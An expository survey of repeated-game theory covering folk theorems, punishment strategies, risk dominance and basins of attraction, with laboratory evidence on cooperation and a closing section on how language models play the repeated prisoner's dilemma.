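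The minimax payoff is 0, since two players can hold the third to nothing by choosing different moves. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, at any δ below 1. The proof starts from the fact that each player, even one who randomises, plays one of the two moves with probability at least ½. At least two of the three players must favour the same move, so the remaining player can choose it too and get a match with probability at least ½ × ½ = 1/4.

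Now let a be the lowest average that any subgame perfect equilibrium can give. In every round, at least one player can get 1/4 immediately, and whatever happens next, the average from then on will be at least a. For that player not to deviate in the worst equilibrium, it must be that

a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa

which simplifies to a ≥ 1/4. (If no equilibrium gives exactly a, the same argument works with equilibria that come arbitrarily close to it.) Players who did not discount at all could sustain any average above 0, so here even a tiny amount of discounting changes the result.

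The example is extreme because the three players always receive the same payoff. Nobody can punish one player without punishing everyone, or reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players excludes such cases by requiring "full dimensionality", which means that the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. Some players' payoffs can then rise a little while another's stays unchanged.

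The strategies use that freedom to reward the punishers. If one player deviates, the others minimax that player for a fixed number of rounds. Everyone then moves to a new agreement that gives each punisher, but not the offender, a small bonus in every round. Anyone who deviates during the punishment or afterwards becomes the new offender and loses the bonus.

A small bonus is enough because it lasts forever, while the loss from punishing is temporary. Suppose a player who punishes loses 2 points a round for five rounds, or at most 10 points in total. A bonus of 0.1 a round from then on is worth about 9.5 points at δ = 0.99, which is slightly too little, and about 19.5 at δ = 0.995.

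Full dimensionality is more than the theorem needs. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) show that it is enough if no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of scale and starting point. Deterring a player from refusing to punish only requires treating that player differently from the original offender, so it must only be possible to treat any two players differently. Peter Sorensen of MIT told them of a small error in the 1986 proof, which overlooked targets on the lower edge of the feasible set, and they suggested a way to repair it.

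### Punishing at random

Another difficulty arises when minimaxing someone requires random moves, as in matching pennies. The other players can see which move a punisher made but not the odds behind it, so the punisher could simply choose the move that gives them the highest payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by giving a punisher whose move happens to bring a higher payoff a smaller bonus later, reduced by exactly enough to leave no reason to prefer one move to another.

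This adjustment has to fit the value of δ precisely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, which seems a reasonable demand when players know only roughly how patient the others are. It finds that players can still sustain a large set of payoffs, but a smaller one than in the standard folk theorem, because it is hard to keep anyone willing to randomise. The loss grows as players observe each other less well.

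### Why the prisoner's dilemma hardly needs these theorems

In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger already holds a defector to the minimax payoff, and the players would carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, treat the game as a trivial case in which Nash and subgame perfect equilibria yield the same payoffs.

Friedman's strategies can therefore sustain every feasible payoff above 1, including the split of 1.2 and 4.2. Suppose a public draw determines when the favoured player cooperates. The other player is most tempted to defect in those rounds, since defecting would raise that round's payoff from 3 to 5 and lower the expected payoff in each later round by only 0.2. Cooperating is worthwhile if 0.2δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), so δ must be at least about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for equal cooperation.

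The later theorems matter when the one-shot equilibrium gives players more than their minimax payoffs. For example, two firms choosing how much to produce may each make a profit in the one-shot equilibrium, although either could eliminate the other's profit by flooding the market. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman's theorem doesn't cover an outcome in which one firm leads and the other supplies what is left of the market. The follower may earn less than in the one-shot equilibrium, so the threat of returning to that equilibrium would not deter it from deviating.

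### Known endings and imperfect observation

Cooperation can also survive in a game of known length if the players have something to lose near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", for example by being committed to grim trigger. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, their formula implies that a 1 percent chance keeps rational players cooperating at least until fewer than 250 rounds remain. Other kinds of craziness can support any individually rational payoffs in a two-player game. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain that craziness is unnecessary when a single round has several equilibria with different payoffs, because players can plan to play the better ones in a final phase and threaten to play the worse ones if someone deviates. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable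 Deposits*, create a similar threat with money. Players pay a deposit each round to a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end unless they were the first to deviate. This can work in a prisoner's dilemma of only two or three rounds, but the intermediary must see every move and keep to the refund rule.

All of these punishments depend on finding out who deviated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal, provided that different players' deviations affect the signal in different ways. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025), players see only their neighbours' moves and pass on the news. The theorem holds for every suitable game only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed, so that nobody depends on a single go-between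 who might lie. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players use statistical tests to judge whether the others are choosing their moves with the agreed probabilities. Innocent players are sometimes punished, and the strategies are only approximately an equilibrium. Players must also be more patient when detection is slow. If a δ of 0.5 would be enough with immediate detection, an expected delay of ten rounds raises the required δ to about 0.93, even before allowing for false alarms.

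## Many equilibria, and which one people reach, 1986 to 2026

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including permanent defection, steady cooperation and a lopsided deal in which one player averages 1.2 and the other 4.2. If we plot one player's average payoff against the other's, the pairs that players can sustain in equilibrium come to cover two thirds of the area of all possible pairs as δ approaches 1. In the remaining third, at least one player averages less than 1.

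Over a limited stretch of play, equilibrium rules out even less. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that any finite sequence of moves in this game can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. Suppose Ann defects and Bob cooperates for the first n rounds, both cooperate from then on, and any departure from the plan leads to permanent defection. Bob's discounted average payoff is 3δⁿ if he follows the plan and 1 if he refuses at the start. He would therefore accept up to ten rounds of exploitation at δ = 0.9, and up to 109 at δ = 0.99. In the second case, an observer who saw Ann exploit Bob in each of the first hundred rounds could not rule out that both were following an equilibrium.

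Many economists have found this unsatisfying. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2016 survey of laboratory experiments, quotes Jean Tirole, who in 1988 called the many equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin, who wrote in 1993 that the theory had been "somewhat disappointing" because it "does not make sharp predictions". Rasmusen advises anyone building a model on an infinitely repeated game to show that the favoured equilibrium exists and why the players would reach it. A common shortcut is to assume that players will settle on an equilibrium that they cannot all improve on. Tirole called this a natural method for studying firms that collude, but experiments are needed to test whether people really do it.

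### What the theory still rules out

The theory does make some firm predictions. Players who know which round is the last should defect throughout, and players whose δ is below the critical discount factor should not be able to keep up mutual cooperation. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó 2005) tested both predictions on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

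In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths under the die, so the expected number of rounds could not explain any difference between the two halves. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each treatment, when students were still learning.

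| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuation probability 3/4** | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| **Exactly four rounds** | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| **Continuation probability 1/2** | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| **Exactly two rounds** | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |

In the last round of the four-round game, students cooperated about as often as in a single meeting, where the rate was roughly 10 percent. When the game ended at random, they cooperated more from the start. Expecting longer games doesn't seem to be the reason, since 93 percent of people in a separate test guessed the correct length or a shorter one.

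The theory was less accurate for the four-round game as a whole. It predicted that nobody would cooperate in the first round, but a third of students did. Cooperation over all four rounds fell with practice, from 32 percent in the first game to 21 percent in the tenth. The advantage of random endings may not hold in every game. The survey cites a 2015 experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people contributed no more to a public good when the ending was random, although their contributions fell less towards the end.

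To test the second prediction, Dal Bó used two payoff tables, both with T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45. The critical discount factors for mutual cooperation are 0.54 and 0.45, so at δ = 0.5 only the second table allows it. As the theory predicted, mutual cooperation was rare with the first table, occurring in 3.2 percent of rounds. With the second it was more common, but still occurred in only 18.8 percent. The thresholds for taking turns cooperating are 0.38 and 0.64, so at δ = 0.5 only the first table allows that. One player cooperated alone in 28.6 percent of rounds with the first table and 25.5 percent with the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

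### Can evolution choose between equilibria?

One way to narrow the set of equilibria is to ask which strategies would survive if successful ones spread and others died out, but the answers conflict. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 1992 that, under certain conditions, evolutionarily stable strategies must be cooperative. Oscar Volij found in 2002 that constant defection is the only strategy that lasts in the long run when players occasionally change strategy at random.

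Both models use strategies simple enough for a machine with a limited memory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, conclude from this literature that the result depends heavily on the definition of stability and on how a model penalizes complexity. Complexity could matter because tit for tat never retaliates among other cooperators. If remembering the other player's last move lowers a player's payoff even slightly, players who always cooperate will do slightly better, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. It is not obvious how large this penalty would be for a person, or how long evolution would take to act on it.

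### The risk of cooperating first

Another approach accounts for a player's uncertainty about what the other will do. The critical discount factor for grim trigger assumes that the other player is certain to cooperate at first, but someone meeting a stranger can't be sure of that. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed this kind of uncertainty in 1988 with the idea of risk dominance, which Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo later applied to repeated games.

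They simplify the game to two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. The total discounted payoffs are:

| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. That means the first row must add up to more than the second. The term δP/(1 − δ) appears in both rows and cancels, which leaves

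R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ)

R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S)

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is δ = 3/5 = 0.6. At that δ, grim trigger earns 7.5 against itself and 1.5 against always defect, while always defect earns 6.5 against grim trigger and 2.5 against itself. Both pairs add up to 9, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy expects the same payoff from both. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with those beliefs does better by defecting.

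The sucker's payoff S has no effect on the grim trigger threshold, because neither player expects to receive it while both are cooperating. It does affect risk dominance, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets S in the first round. If S fell from 0 to −5, mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium for δ of at least 0.5, but it would be risk dominant only from 0.8. Blonski, Spagnolo and Peter Ockenfels found in laboratory experiments that changing S changes how often people cooperate.

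The even odds are arbitrary. A related measure instead uses how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperation is worth trying. Suppose δ is 0.75. Against a grim trigger player, grim trigger earns 12 and always defect earns 8, a lead of 4 points for grim trigger. Against a player who always defects, grim trigger earns 3 and always defect earns 4, a deficit of 1 point. If p is the probability that the other player uses grim trigger, defecting is better when 4p < 1 − p, or p < 0.2. This range of beliefs is called the basin of attraction of always defect, and its size is 0.2.

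With the standard payoffs, the basin of attraction of constant defection covers every belief short of certainty that the other player will cooperate at δ = 0.5. It shrinks to half of them at 0.6, where cooperation becomes risk dominant, and to 1/17 at 0.9. Tit for tat players needed the same 1/17 share of the population to do better than defectors when everyone met at random. Tit for tat and grim trigger earn the same against each other and against constant defectors, so these figures hold whichever of the two a cooperator uses.

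### What 266 students did

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment compared these ideas by letting people play many games under the same conditions. They recruited 266 students at New York University, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games for money, with a new random pairing for each game. The payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 were the same in every session. The reward R (32, 40 or 48) and the continuation probability (1/2 or 3/4) varied only between sessions.

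As R rises, the critical discount factor for mutual cooperation falls from 0.72 to 0.40 to 0.08, and the one for risk dominance falls from 0.82 to 0.61 to 0.39. The last column of the table gives the share of first-round choices across all games that were cooperative.

| δ | R | Equilibrium? | Risk dominant? | Basin of always defect | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No | No | 1 | 9.8% |
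| 1/2 | 40 | Yes | No | 0.72 | 18.7% |
| 1/2 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 39.0% |
| 3/4 | 32 | Yes | No | 0.81 | 25.6% |
| 3/4 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 61.1% |
| 3/4 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 85.1% |

Students cooperated more as δ rose at every R, and as R rose at every δ. But even though mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in two treatments where it was not risk dominant, at least 74 percent of first moves there were defections.

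The basin also explains a result that the equilibrium threshold does not. The students cooperated much more with δ = 3/4 and R = 40 than with δ = 1/2 and R = 48, even though δ is only 0.35 above the threshold in the first case and 0.42 above it in the second. The basin is smaller in the first case. The measure isn't perfect, since it puts the treatments with 18.7 and 25.6 percent in the wrong order.

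The treatments diverged as students gained experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29 percent of first-round choices in the earliest games to under 6 percent after about 110 rounds of play. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31 to 22 percent, and where it was risk dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 percent. Sessions varied a lot, and in three of the nine with risk-dominant cooperation, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. The treatment with δ = 3/4 and R = 48 was the only one in which every session reached a high level of cooperation.

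Luck in the early pairings may account for some of that. In every treatment, students were more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, by about 34 percentage points when δ = 3/4 and R = 40. A few uncooperative early partners could therefore have made a whole group more cautious, while another group with the same payoffs learned to cooperate.

These results are hard to reconcile with either kind of evolutionary model. Cooperation reached 85 percent in the most favourable treatment, which should not have happened if constant defection always won in the end. But cooperation did not rise in every treatment where it was an equilibrium, as it should have if it always won.

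### Why early experiments found little effect

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random endings to laboratory experiments in 1978. As they raised the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.5 and then 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 30 and then 36 percent. In their 1983 experiment it rose from 18 to 37 percent and then fell to 29, and Roth later called the evidence "equivocal".

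In those experiments, the subjects played against a fixed strategy instead of each other, and their pay was not proportional to their points. But the most important weakness seems to have been that they played only one game under each set of conditions. In the 2011 experiment, too, behaviour in the first game was a poor guide to behaviour in later ones. With R = 40, 54 percent of students cooperated in the first round at δ = 1/2 and only 37 percent at δ = 3/4, the reverse of the later pattern.

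In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. They used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. The table shows the percentage of people predicted to cooperate in the first round with the 1978 payoffs.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
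|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| **Seventh game** | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20 | 50 | 81 |

The effect of δ on cooperation is small in the first game and more than four times as large by the fifteenth. Much of the change comes from people learning to defect when δ is low.

Across all the data, 49 percent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 percent did where it was not. In the first game the figures were 51 and 34 percent, so the gap grew because cooperation fell where it was not an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 56 percent cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant, and 16 percent did where it was not. Where cooperation was risk dominant, people cooperated more as the basin of always defect became smaller. Nearly three quarters of the subjects came from papers by one or both of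 the survey's authors, but they report that the main results hold without those papers.

About half of the players did not try to reach the best available equilibrium, even though they had six games in which to learn. This counts against the simplifying assumption that players will find it.

### Larger groups

With more players, each has to guess what several others will do. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to isolate this problem. Players earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Cooperating always cost a player a fixed amount in the current round, either $9 or $1, and helped the others only if the whole group cooperated. The continuation probability was 3/4.

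The critical discount factor is 0.5 when cooperating costs $9 and 0.1 when it costs $1, regardless of the number of players. The basin of attraction, however, does depend on the number of players. At a cost of $9, cooperating in the first round gives up $9 for certain and brings an expected $27 later if all the others cooperate too, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they all cooperate is at least 1/3. If there is one other player, that player must be at least 33 percent likely to cooperate. If there are three others who decide independently, each must be at least 69 percent likely to cooperate, because 0.69³ is about 1/3.

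The researchers chose the group sizes so that two pairs of treatments had equal basins. The 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh each played 20 repeated games, and the table shows how often they cooperated in the last five.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Basin | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
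| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

When cooperating cost $9, going from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation, although the equilibrium condition had not changed. Group size should have made no difference if players had expected the others to all make the same choice. In later rounds, the two treatments with a basin of 0.33 had similar cooperation rates, as the independent version of the measure predicts. It predicted first-round choices much less accurately. People were much more willing to try cooperating when it cost only $1, even if the attempt usually failed.

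The students changed how they played when the group size changed, despite what they had learned first. First-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 percent when the researchers reduced groups from four to two halfway through a session. It declined more slowly when they enlarged groups from two to four, reaching 17 percent by the last game.

Letting people talk had a larger effect than any of this. In one version of the game, fewer than 1 percent cooperated in the first round without messages. When players could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95 percent cooperated in the first round and 80 percent were still cooperating later. A dozen firms might be patient enough to keep prices high but still fail to do so unless they can discuss it first.

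### Language models

Researchers have also run these games on large language models, and the results vary widely between models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the standard payoffs and gave each game a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after every round. As that chance rose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and then 2 percent of its moves, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88, 87 and then 96 percent. At a 75 percent chance of ending, δ is 0.25, too low for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. But they ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful strategies multiplied, so the figures do not isolate the effect of δ. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated part of Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3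 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' average cooperation was 38 percent at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, whereas Dal Bó's students had gone from 27 to 38 percent. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in games of known length, mostly ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the tenth round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. Cooperation also differed greatly between older and newer models from the same developer, falling from 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, and rising from 8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.
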